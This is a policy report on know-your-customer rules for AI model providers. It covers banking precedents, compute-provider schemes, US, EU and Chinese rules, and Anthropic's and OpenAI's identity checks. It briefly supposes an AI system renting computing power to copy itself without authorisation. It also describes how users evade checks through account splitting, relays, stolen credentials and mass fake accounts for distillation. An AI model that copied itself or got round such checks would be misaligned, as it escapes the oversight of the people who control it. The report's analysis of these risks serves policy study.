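# Know-your-customer rules for access to powerful AI models, open and closed

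## What is a know-your-customer rule, and what would it ask of an AI provider?

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a supplier to identify its customers, judge their risk, watch their activity and act on what it finds. Governments have applied such rules to banks for decades to catch money launderers and people who finance terrorism. A KYC rule for artificial intelligence would place similar duties on companies that supply powerful models, and require them to refuse or restrict some users.

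Supporters hope to reduce several harms. A criminal group or a hostile state could use a model to break into computer systems. Someone with little training in biology could use one to design a weapon. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) named both dangers when it proposed such a scheme for companies that rent out computing power. A competitor could copy some of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. A person or company under sanctions or export controls could also use an online service to obtain what they may not buy outright. Egan and Heim noted in 2023 that Chinese organisations could still rent the power of advanced AI chips through the cloud, even though the United States restricted exports of those chips to China.

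### How the duty works in a bank

The main US law is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress expanded in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, enforces it. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a joint body of the federal bank regulators, gives the practical detail in its manual for bank examiners.

The first step is to verify the customer's identity. According to FFIEC's *Customer Identification Program* (2021), a bank must obtain a name, a date of birth, an address and an identification number before it opens an account for an individual. An American normally gives a taxpayer number, and a foreigner can give a passport number and the country of issue. The bank then has a reasonable time to check these details. Regulators expect most individuals to show an unexpired government document with a photograph,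 though a bank may also compare the details with a credit agency's file or a public database. The bank must form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is, but it need not prove every detail. It must also decide in advance when to refuse an account if it cannot form that belief, and what the customer may do with the account while the checks continue.

A company can pass these checks and still hide the people behind it, so under FFIEC's *Beneficial Ownership Requirements for Legal Entity Customers*, banks must identify every individual who owns 25 percent or more of the company, directly or indirectly, plus one person who controls or manages it. That comes to between one and five people per company. The bank must verify their identities, but it may take the company's word that they are the owners unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on this. Since February 2026, under a FinCEN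 order, banks no longer have to identify and verify these people again each time an existing company customer opens another account, and on November 17 FinCEN proposed making that relief permanent, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026).

Once the bank knows who the customer is, it has to judge what risk the customer poses, a step called customer due diligence. Under FFIEC's *Customer Due Diligence*, the bank works out what the customer wants the account for and builds a risk profile from the services involved, the type of customer and where the customer does business. The rules don't set fixed grades of risk. For an ordinary savings account, the bank may learn enough from the type of account alone. For riskier customers, it does "enhanced" due diligence, asking about the source of their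 money, their financial statements, their major customers and suppliers, and the volume of payments they expect to make.

The bank then monitors the customer's activity against this profile. If a shop that described a local trade starts wiring large sums abroad, the mismatch draws attention. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting* gives examples of the filters banks use. One picks out cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, and another picks out small sums that add up to something like $30,000 over 15 days. It also acknowledges that no bank can detect every illicit transaction that passes through it.

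Banks send the government two main kinds of report. One is the currency transaction report, which is required whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. FFIEC's *Currency Transaction Reporting* requires a bank to file one within 15 days whenever a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in one business day, counting transactions at all its branches. Certain customers are exempt.

The suspicious activity report depends on judgement. The regulation, in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, covers transactions of at least $5,000 where the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect one of the following:

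- the money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to disguise its origin;
- the customer designed the transaction to evade the reporting rules;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for this customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation.

The bank has 30 days from detection to file the report, or 60 if it has not identified a suspect. It must not tell the customer, and the law protects it from being sued over the report. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* reported in September 2026 that the Treasury was considering raising these dollar thresholds and giving banks some credit for how long they have known a client. People have long disputed whether the reports are worth their cost.

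Publishing a threshold encourages people to stay just below it. Bank customers do this by splitting large cash deposits into smaller ones. Congress made this practice, known as structuring, a crime in itself, including when the deposits are spread over several days and several banks.

Banks must also keep records, generally for five years, according to eCFR's *Nature of records and retention period* (2010). For a customer's identifying details, the five years start only when the account closes, as FFIEC's *Appendix P* explains, so a bank may hold them for decades.

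These rules did not work without enforcement. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks took it seriously until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

### Who supplies an AI model

In banking it is usually plain which institution owes the duty. In AI it depends on how the model reaches the user.

A developer is the organisation that trains a model. Training produces the model weights, a very large set of numbers, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the weights stay with the developer or its partners, and users reach the model only through a service. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, anyone can download, run and alter the weights.

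A host is a company that runs a model, either its own or another developer's, on its servers and sells access to it. Many people use open-weight models through a host because large models need expensive hardware. The same open-weight model can run on a host's service with accounts, payments and logs, or on a private machine with none of these. A KYC rule could apply to hosted open-weight models in much the same way as to closed models.

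Developers and hosts also apply safeguards, which stop a model from helping with harmful requests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the measures that Google DeepMind considers. Developers can train the model to refuse such requests, monitor its use, and limit a dangerous ability to vetted users and uses. Monitoring can rely on classifiers, which are programs that score how likely a request is to be harmful. Refusal training and classifiers can treat every user alike, but limiting access requires the supplier to know something about the person asking, which KYC is meant to provide. Shah and colleagues would use these measures once tests show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which serious misuse becomes possible.

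### The steps carried over to AI

Egan and Heim adapted the banking duties for companies that rent out computing power for training. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and the nationality and home address of each beneficial owner. It would check these against government registries and sanctions lists, ask what the customer wants the computing power for, and watch for use that doesn't fit the answer. It would report customers who match a high-risk profile, for instance because the source of their funding is unclear. Much of this would also apply to a company that supplies finished models, but that company has more kinds of customer and has to decide what to monitor.

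**Who is the customer?** The simplest case is a consumer with a chat account, who resembles an individual customer of a bank. A software developer may instead reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and those requests may come from thousands of people who use the developer's app. A company may sign one contract for its entire staff, in which case a check identifies the company and perhaps its owners, but not the employee using the model.

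An AI provider may have no dealings at all with a reseller's client. Banking rules address a similar problem in two ways. When an agent opens an account for someone else, FFIEC's identification rules treat the other person as the customer. A bank may also rely on another financial institution's ownership checks if that institution is federally regulated and certifies every year, under a contract, that it runs a proper programme. An AI rule could borrow both solutions, but the second works only if resellers have an equivalent duty and somebody inspects them.

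Banking identification rules also exclude people who only cash a cheque or send a single wire transfer, because they have no formal relationship with the bank. The same gap would arise with a chatbot that anyone can use without an account, so an AI rule would have to exempt the chatbot, limit what it can do, or require an account.

For a bank, a transaction is a deposit, a withdrawal, a transfer, a loan or some other movement of value. For an AI provider, at least three things could count as a transaction, and they work differently.

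- A prompt, meaning a single request, is the smallest unit. It is easy to log but often too small to judge.
- An agent run is a task in which the model takes many steps by itself, such as searching, writing code and running it. The provider can see how the steps fit together, so a run is closer to a pattern of payments than to one payment.
- A download of open weights happens once. The supplier may learn who took the file, but what that person does with it leaves no trace in the supplier's logs.

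Finance has a version of the download problem too. Some people keep cryptocurrency in "unhosted" wallets, which they control without a company in between. In 2020 FinCEN proposed requiring banks and money services businesses to verify identities and file reports when dealings with such wallets exceeded $10,000. These companies would have had to collect details about people with whom they had no relationship. FinCEN withdrew the proposal on October 5, 2026, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules*.

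The banking test for suspicious activity that carries over best to AI is whether a customer acts out of character. If a bookkeeping firm's account began to probe the networks of electricity companies, the provider would have reason to ask why. The test for evasion also carries over, since one person might spread a forbidden project over several accounts. For distillation, the warning sign would be the volume and pattern of questions more than the content of any one, because each may be harmless. Enforcing sanctions requires checking names, owners and locations, and the prompts may not help.

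An AI rule would also need to designate a recipient for the reports. Banks send theirs to FinCEN, and the law protects them from lawsuits for doing so and forbids them to warn the customer. Without similar provisions, an AI company that reported a customer would have to choose the recipient itself and bear the legal risk.

### Where the comparison fails

Every bank transfer has an amount, a sender and a recipient, and a computer can add up the amounts without knowing what the money is for. A prompt has no comparable amount, and no second party whose name an AI provider could check against a list. The provider can read the prompt's content but can seldom determine its purpose from that.

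No filter on the text of prompts can separate a legitimate user from a criminal when both send the same prompt. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank sceptical of broad KYC mandates for AI, gives the example of two users who ask a model to map which services on a network are exposed to the outside. One is looking for weaknesses in the network of a rural hospital system, on the hospitals' behalf. The other belongs to a ransomware gang, which locks up victims' data for money.

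A supporter of KYC can draw the opposite conclusion from the same example, since information about the user is what would tell the two apart. Cato answers that honest firms will describe themselves truthfully and criminals will lie. That objection is weaker when the provider can check a user's claims with outside sources. For example, the provider could ask a hospital to confirm that it hired a tester, rather than rely on what the user typed into a registration form. Cato accepts identity checks when a developer gives a small group of partners early access to its most capable systems, where such confirmation is practical.

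Computing power can be measured, much as money can. Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, and Egan and Heim note that a provider can convert those hours into a total number of calculations without looking at the customer's data. Their scheme can therefore use a numerical threshold, like the $10,000 threshold for cash reports. But the customer's purpose is still hard to establish. Training a model and running one can both take a great deal of computing power, and some cloud services use "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to see the customer's data.

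Evasion may also be easier than in banking. A person who structures deposits has to carry cash to several counters. Cato points out that an AI user can split a task among accounts and providers, or run part of it on an open-weight model at home, with less effort and less chance of being noticed. Egan and Heim expected the same tactic from buyers of computing power and wanted providers to share information about it, although they warned that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. For banks, the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989, sets common standards for national laws and lists countries that fail to apply them, so a customer refused by one bank will probably face similar questions at the next.

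### Four different questions

Arguments about KYC for AI often run together four questions about a user, and the evidence that answers one may be useless for another.

Identity verification means checking who a person is. Anthropic, for example, asks for a physical government document and a selfie, and rejects photocopies, student cards and digital driving licences (*Identity verification*). An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images.

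A provider can check a person's age without learning their name. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* describes a procedure in which an outside firm, Yoti, checks a selfie, an identity document or a proof of age from its own app. Yoti deletes the personal data and sends Anthropic only a pass or a fail. This kind of check is not KYC, because the provider still does not know who its customer is.

Many identity checks do not establish a person's nationality. A passport shows it, but US banks accept documents that show either nationality or residence, so a customer can use a driving licence without giving evidence of citizenship. Immigration status is a separate matter. The amendments that FinCEN proposed in November 2026 expressly say that banks may ask about the lawful immigration and employment status of a company's owners, but Holland & Knight note that they do not require banks to ask in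 every case. A company can be registered in one country and have its owners in a second and its engineers in a third, so a rule has to specify which country counts.

To decide whether someone can be trusted with a model's full skill at finding software flaws, a provider needs evidence such as an employer, a professional record, or written permission to test a particular network. A passport is not enough, because a ransomware criminal may have a genuine one. A scheme that gives vetted users abilities that safeguards withhold from everyone else is called a trusted-access programme. Each approval covers a specific ability, since a good record in network security is no reason to help someone with virology. The provider does not always need to know the individual's name. A hospital could vouch for its tester and accept responsibility for what the tester does, and the provider would then have to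 verify the hospital.

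## Who has proposed such rules for AI, and which are law?

China requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to establish their users' real identities. The European Union imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable models, but vetting users is one safeguard they may choose, not a requirement. In the United States, Congress had not passed any federal AI law as of October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The executive branch had acted by other means, such as the export directive of June 2026.

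The first detailed American proposals dealt mostly with organisations that rent computing power to train a model. Users of finished models received less attention, although they would commit most of the misuse KYC is meant to prevent.

### Buyers of computing power

Microsoft made an early proposal in its May 2023 report, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. Developers of powerful models would have to know which cloud their models ran on. For sensitive uses, whichever company dealt directly with the customer (the developer, the app maker or the cloud operator) would have to know who that customer was, so the plan already covered some users of finished models. Labels would also let the public recognise AI-generated content.

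Egan and Heim took up the idea in October 2023 and narrowed it to companies that supply computing power, most of them cloud companies. They proposed checks on any customer, American or foreign, who rented enough to train a frontier model. They measured the amount in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. The threshold would start at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so only a handful of customers would have reached the threshold.

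A cloud provider doesn't always know how much computing power a customer will use, so Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. The provider would cut off access at 100 percent if it had not finished its checks. They expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less than a frontier developer or about as much. Ordering thousands of scarce chips also usually involves negotiating with a sales team, which gives the provider a chance to ask questions.

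The provider would keep a record of each decision to grant or deny computing power above the threshold. The warning signs that could lead it to report a customer to the government included:

- a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive certain US technology;
- strong links to a country of concern, for example through owners, board members or a manager's post at a research institution there;
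- internet addresses in such a country, or large flows of data to and from it;
- a request for far more computing power than leading models normally need.

Some of these signs would also fit an ordinary researcher with colleagues in China, but a report alone would not stop the customer. Egan and Heim wanted refusals to be based on separate rules, and recommended that the government forbid sales above the threshold to organisations on the Entity List without a licence.

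They opposed a general ban on Chinese customers, which a bill in Congress had proposed in July 2023. A seller cannot take back a chip once it has left the country, but a cloud company can end remote access at any time and can see how much the customer uses. A ban would also cost American companies business and push Chinese developers towards suppliers that Washington cannot monitor.

Their argument about cost rested on the small number of customers. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022, and critics of KYC often cite such figures. A scheme for a few very large buyers, served by a few very large cloud companies, would cost much less. That argument doesn't apply to a KYC rule for chatbots, which have many millions of users.

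Egan and Heim wanted a new unit in the Commerce Department to run the scheme, with the power to order a provider to suspend a customer. They also wanted substantial penalties and perhaps rewards for whistleblowers. They saw Microsoft's support as useful goodwill but warned that the government would need outside experts to avoid regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

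They acknowledged that the scheme would miss some small, specialised models that already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons, because these could be trained without a huge cluster. Customers could also lie about their purpose or hide behind shell companies. If the United States acted alone, some customers would move to countries with looser rules.

Egan and Heim's scheme covered only the development of models and left the computing power that runs finished models for later work. This is the most important gap for a rule about users. A ransomware gang that paid for access to someone else's chatbot would not be the cloud company's customer, so nobody would check it.

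They did anticipate that an AI system might try to rent computing power to copy itself. They argued that requiring providers to confirm that every customer was a legitimate legal entity would make it harder for such a system to act without authorisation.

### The Commerce Department's cloud rule

On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department published a proposed rule that would have made part of this plan binding. The rule drew on two presidential orders. Donald Trump's, signed in January 2021, told the department to make cloud companies verify foreign customers so that hackers could not rent American servers anonymously. Joe Biden's, signed in October 2023, added reporting on the training of large AI models. Egan and Heim had suggested building on the 2021 order with light checks for all cloud customers and deeper checks for frontier developers, and the proposed rule was structured similarly.

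The rule covered US providers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processors, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. Each provider would have needed a customer identification programme. For a foreign customer, it would have collected a name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to reach the account. It would also have identified beneficial owners, using the same 25 percent ownership test as banks. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have needed their own programmes, and the US provider would have had to make sure they had them.

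Providers would have had to certify their programmes to the Commerce Department every year and keep the records for two years after an account closed or fell out of use. The department could have exempted providers that ran an approved anti-abuse programme. It could also have restricted or banned accounts for particular foreign people or places.

The rule was about foreigners, but providers cannot tell who is foreign without asking. In practice, they would have had to ask every new customer, including Americans, some questions.

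The AI reporting requirement would have applied much more narrowly. A provider would have had 15 days to tell Commerce about any transaction with a foreign person that could result in training a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. The report would have named the customer and described the training run, including its estimated size and its dates.

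Biden's order set a provisional test, which Commerce could revise, covering models that needed more than 10^26 operations to train and that trained on a cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of exactly that capacity would reach the threshold in about eleven and a half days. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the government's threshold was roughly five times the one Egan and Heim had suggested.

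Under the rule's definition of infrastructure, the identity check would have applied to a foreigner who rented an American server to run a downloaded model, because the renter chose the software, but not to one who used a finished chatbot, whose provider had already chosen it.

The public comment period closed in April 2024, and the Biden administration left office in January 2025 without making the rule final. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back, which removed the basis for the training reports. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the identity checks still had a legal basis, but no final rule put them into effect.

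*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on November 16, 2026, Commerce issued an interim export-control rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. The roundup does not mention a customer identification programme. But a company cannot refuse Chinese developers without some way of recognising them, so a rule like this creates pressure for identity checks even if it doesn't require them.

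Some members of Congress want to go further. Lau and colleagues describe a revised AI OVERWATCH Act that would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Egan and Heim advised against a blanket ban on cloud access in 2023.

### California's attempt

SB 1047, a bill California's legislature passed in 2024, would have applied to American customers as well as foreign ones. Most of its duties fell on the developers of very large models, but one section would have required companies that operate large computing clusters to have written procedures for any customer who used enough computing power to train a "covered model". In most cases, that meant a model that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

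The operator would have had to ask for the customer's identity, payment details, contact details and business purpose, then assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would have had to validate the information again each time the same customer came back for a similar amount of computing power. It would also have had to log internet addresses and access times, keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request. Finally, it would have had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

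SB 1047 was stricter than the federal proposal in some respects, since it would have required computing providers to ask customers their purpose and to have a means of stopping them. But like the federal proposal, it would not have required anyone to identify users of the finished model. A developer that trained in its own data centre would have had no outside provider to question it, though the bill's other duties would still have applied.

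Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a narrower law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which omits the duty on operators of computing clusters.

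That law took effect in January 2026. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, large developers must make their safety frameworks public and notify the state of critical incidents. In New York, the RAISE Act will apply from January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws regulate how a developer manages risk, and Tam's summary lists no customer checks among their requirements.

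### The bills of 2026

Safety frameworks have become the usual tool for regulating frontier models. In these documents, developers explain how they will test for serious risks and what they will do about them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around writing and publishing them. A framework can include user vetting, but a law can require a framework without requiring vetting.

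Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. The July text covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later modifications. Its framework duties apply to developers that, over the previous three years, had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

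The bill addresses much the same misuse that motivates KYC. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For example, a model could help someone make a biological or cyber weapon by providing assistance that is not publicly available.

Its list of nine items that a framework must cover includes risk thresholds, outside assessment, security of the weights and incident response. None of the nine concerns users' identities. The developer must explain how it decides whether to release a model after reviewing the risks and its countermeasures, but it chooses those countermeasures itself.

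A regulator could change that. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days after enactment to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Those requirements must cover the nine items "at a minimum", which seems to leave room to add others. The Under Secretary could try to add identity checks for models with strong cyberattack capabilities, though a developer might argue in court that Congress never mentioned such checks.

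Trahan has been rewriting the bill and published a summary of the changes on November 19. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the new version would keep state laws that protect people more strongly. The July version would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. A state KYC rule doesn't fit neatly into any of these fields, so it might have survived under the July version, but it would be more likely to survive under the new one.

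Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have proposed the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, greater transparency, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model, but not user identification. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release, and the models would have to meet government safety standards.

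Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The government would examine the developer and its model rather than the people who will use it. If the final law allows conditional approval, the government could still require the developer to restrict who may use the model.

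Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare these three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison does not mention a duty to identify or vet users in any of them. The summary may omit minor clauses, but it would be odd to leave out a general KYC duty, which would affect every customer of every large AI company. They also note that most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

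Anthropic has circulated a draft AI safety bill. Covered developers would test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Registered outside evaluators would regularly review the developers. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. The law firm's summary lists no requirement to vet users, although Anthropic voluntarily checks some of its users.

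For KYC, Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act differ mainly in how much the regulator could add later. In comments reproduced in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the rulemaking powers very strong in FRONTIER and almost nonexistent in Anthropic's draft. If he is right, adding a federal duty to check users under Anthropic's draft would probably require a new act of Congress. Bullock also warns that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse broad rulemaking powers.

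Other bills come closer to the question of who is using a model, without turning into KYC rules:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of very costly systems to keep the ability to shut them down. This could include cutting off users, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains. It would be a way to stop a system, with no test to separate trustworthy users from the rest.
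- The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines on tracking AI agents and verifying who built them. Knowing an agent's builder can help when something goes wrong, but the person who gives the agent its instructions may be someone else.
- The GUARD Act would check the ages of chatbot users in order to protect children.

The BLADE Act (S. 5252) deals with distillation, which alone does not make it a KYC rule. Identity checks could help a developer notice that many accounts belong to one competitor, but Congress could also punish distillation itself, for instance through sanctions, and leave developers to decide how to detect it. Lau and colleagues list the bill among those whose language lawmakers have circulated for possible inclusion in the annual defence bill.

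None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that do not pass before the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the American proposals, and the European Commission can also designate models below that level. Developers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

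The Act does not require developers to identify their users. The subject comes up in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can use to show they comply. Its safety and security chapter gives examples of safeguards, such as filtering training data, monitoring prompts and answers, and teaching the model to refuse. Another is to release a model in stages. A developer might at first limit API access to vetted users, widen access as it gains experience, or not offer the weights for public download.

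A company that signs the Code must show that its safeguards together reduce the risk to an acceptable level and can withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. Staged access is optional, but if filters and refusals prove too weak for a particular model, vetting users could become the most practical way to meet that standard. A company that does not sign, such as Meta, must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties.

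These rules also apply to open-weight developers. The Act exempts many open-source models from some paperwork, but not those that pose systemic risk. Developers of such models must explain how they will control that risk after releasing the weights, which is difficult with safeguards that depend on user accounts.

### China

China required identity checks for some online services before it had rules on chatbots. Under the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in 2017, companies must obtain users' real identity information before providing certain services, such as messaging and information publishing. In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis", meaning technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video, extended this requirement to AI. Providers must verify users through a mobile phone number, an identity card number, a company's registration code or a national online identity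 service. They may not let unverified users publish information through the service.

A phone number is enough because Chinese mobile operators must register customers under their real names. The AI company can therefore rely on the operator's check, much as an American bank may rely on another bank's ownership checks.

The Interim Measures for generative AI services followed in August 2023. A draft published that April would have expressly required users to give their real identity, but the final text instead requires a service agreement with registered users. The identity requirement therefore still comes mainly from the older rules. The Measures also require a provider that finds a user breaking the law to warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep records and report to the authorities.

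Chinese providers must thus identify users, act against offenders and report them, as they would under a KYC rule. They do not have to assess each customer's risk in advance or make deeper checks before granting access to dangerous capabilities. Their duties also do not depend on how capable the model is. The Measures cover a weak chatbot that is open to the public, but not a much stronger model that a company uses only internally. Chinese regulators mainly want to trace whoever creates and spreads unlawful content, which they define broadly enough to include political speech.

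The duty applies to services offered to the public in China. A Chinese company that runs an open-weight model as a public chatbot has this duty no matter who trained the model. The rules do not require developers to identify people who download the weights, and users abroad routinely download Chinese models without any identity check under Chinese law.

### The main instruments compared

| Instrument | Who must check | Whom | Trigger | Open weights | Status |
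|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Suppliers of computing power | Any large customer and its owners | Computation on the scale of GPT-4's training | Covers training, not later downloads | Research proposal, 2023 |
| US cloud rule | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Foreign customers and their owners | Opening an account; extra reports for large training runs | Covers foreigners who run downloaded models on rented US servers | Proposed January 2024; not final by January 2025 |
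| California's SB 1047 (cluster duty) | Operators of large clusters | Any customer | Enough computing power to train a covered model | Covers training, not later downloads | Vetoed September 2024 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | No user check among the framework duties | None | More than 10^26 operations, plus size of developer | Release of weights can require a new risk assessment | Bill under revision |
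| SAFE AI Act | No user check in the sponsors' description | None | Frontier models | Government could block release | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | No user check in Hashim and colleagues' comparison | None | Advanced models | Approval needed before release | Announced December 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No user check in Baker Botts' summary | None | Very large models from the biggest developers | A court could halt release | Private draft |
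| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers that choose this safeguard | Users with API access | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Full systemic-risk duties apply | Act is law; Code is voluntary |
| China's real-identity rules | Companies that offer AI services to the public | Users of the service | Public service in China, at any level of ability | Covers public services that run the model, not downloads | Law |

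## How are AI users identified, and how much misuse do the checks stop?

American AI companies check some of their users' identities by choice, since no federal law requires it. Anthropic asks selected users of its Claude models for a government document and a live photograph. OpenAI asks for similar proof before giving organisations access to certain models and features. In describing their checks, neither company says how much misuse they prevent. The best evidence on evasion comes from Anthropic, which says Chinese AI companies have used tens of thousands of false accounts to copy its models' abilities, a practice called distillation.

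### Anthropic's check

Anthropic began asking some consumers for identity documents in April 2026. A privacy policy in force since July 8 covers these checks for Free, Pro and Max accounts, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*.

Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures, according to its page *Identity verification on Claude*, which does not list the capabilities. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives two clearer triggers: signs that an account holder is reselling Claude without permission, and signs that someone is using an account from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran. Anthropic bans accounts that fail this kind of check.

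The identity document must be unexpired, undamaged and legible. When Anthropic asks for a live selfie, a stolen passport is not enough by itself, because the selfie can be compared with the photograph on the document. Someone verifying a business also supplies its legal name, address and registration number.

Anthropic's staff can open the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, though Anthropic does not copy the images that Persona holds. Anthropic can therefore learn much more than it does from its age-checking firm, which reports only a pass or fail. Anthropic is also the "data controller", meaning it decides how its contractors may use the data and how long they keep it. The help page gives no retention period and refers readers to the privacy policy. Gadget Review adds that Persona collects a template of the user's facial geometry, which counts as biometric data.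 Anthropic says it does not train models on verification data or share it for marketing, but will disclose the data when a valid legal process requires it.

A user who fails an identity check can try again several times and then ask for help through a form. Anthropic says a better-lit photograph or a different document usually solves the problem.

A user who passes the identity check can still be banned. An earlier version of the same Anthropic page listed reasons for a ban after verification, including repeated violations of Anthropic's policies, creating an account from an unsupported location, and being under 18. A 17-year-old who verifies with a genuine passport could therefore be banned because it shows their age. Users can appeal a ban.

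### OpenAI's check of organisations

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a "Verified Organization" process that unlocked more advanced models and extra capabilities for organisations using its API. One person's document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and some organisations did not qualify, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported.

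OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes the current process, which has two parts. Customers need one or both, depending on the product. Advertisers need only the business check, in which the organisation gives its legal name, address, contact details, and a description of what it does or how it plans to use OpenAI. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number and official documents, compare the answers with public records, and screen the organisation for risk. The check therefore goes beyond identity verification and includes some customer due diligence.

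OpenAI's identity check resembles Anthropic's. It requires an original government document with a name, date of birth and portrait, and sometimes also a selfie. OpenAI accepts residence permits and work authorisation cards as well as passports, so its check does not always establish nationality either. A person can now verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block someone who attempts more. Someone who wanted a thousand verified accounts would therefore need a thousand documents that pass the check and appear to belong to different people.

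OpenAI will not manually override a refusal or give the organisation details of the decision, though some applicants can retry or appeal. A refused organisation keeps its existing access, so a mistaken refusal denies it only the new feature, whereas a user whom Anthropic checks on suspicion can lose the whole account. OpenAI also asks some individual users for a document to confirm that they are eligible for its services, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company makes no exceptions.

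### What a passed check leaves unknown

A passed check is good evidence that a document was genuine and belonged to the person who showed it that day, but it is not evidence of what that person intends to do.

An identity check does not prove that an employer has agreed to an employee's use of the account. OpenAI may ask for evidence that an employee has authority to complete the verification, but that authority does not cover everything the employee later does with the account. Anthropic's list of requirements for a business includes the applicant's own identity document and the company's registration number, which anyone can look up in many countries. The list does not include proof that the business authorised the applicant.

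The person typing the prompts may not be the person who passed the identity check. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. In account sharing, the holder lends out the account or passes on a digital token that gives access to it. In service redistribution, the holder runs a relay, paid or free, that forwards other people's requests to the model and sends back the answers. A second selfie might catch someone borrowing an account, but it would not catch a relay, because the operator can keep sole control of the account and show the same face every time.

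Thieves can also use a verified customer's access without that customer's knowledge. Anthropic reports that companies selling unauthorised access to Claude often use API credentials stolen from legitimate businesses. In those cases, the identity on file is genuine but belongs to the victim of the theft.

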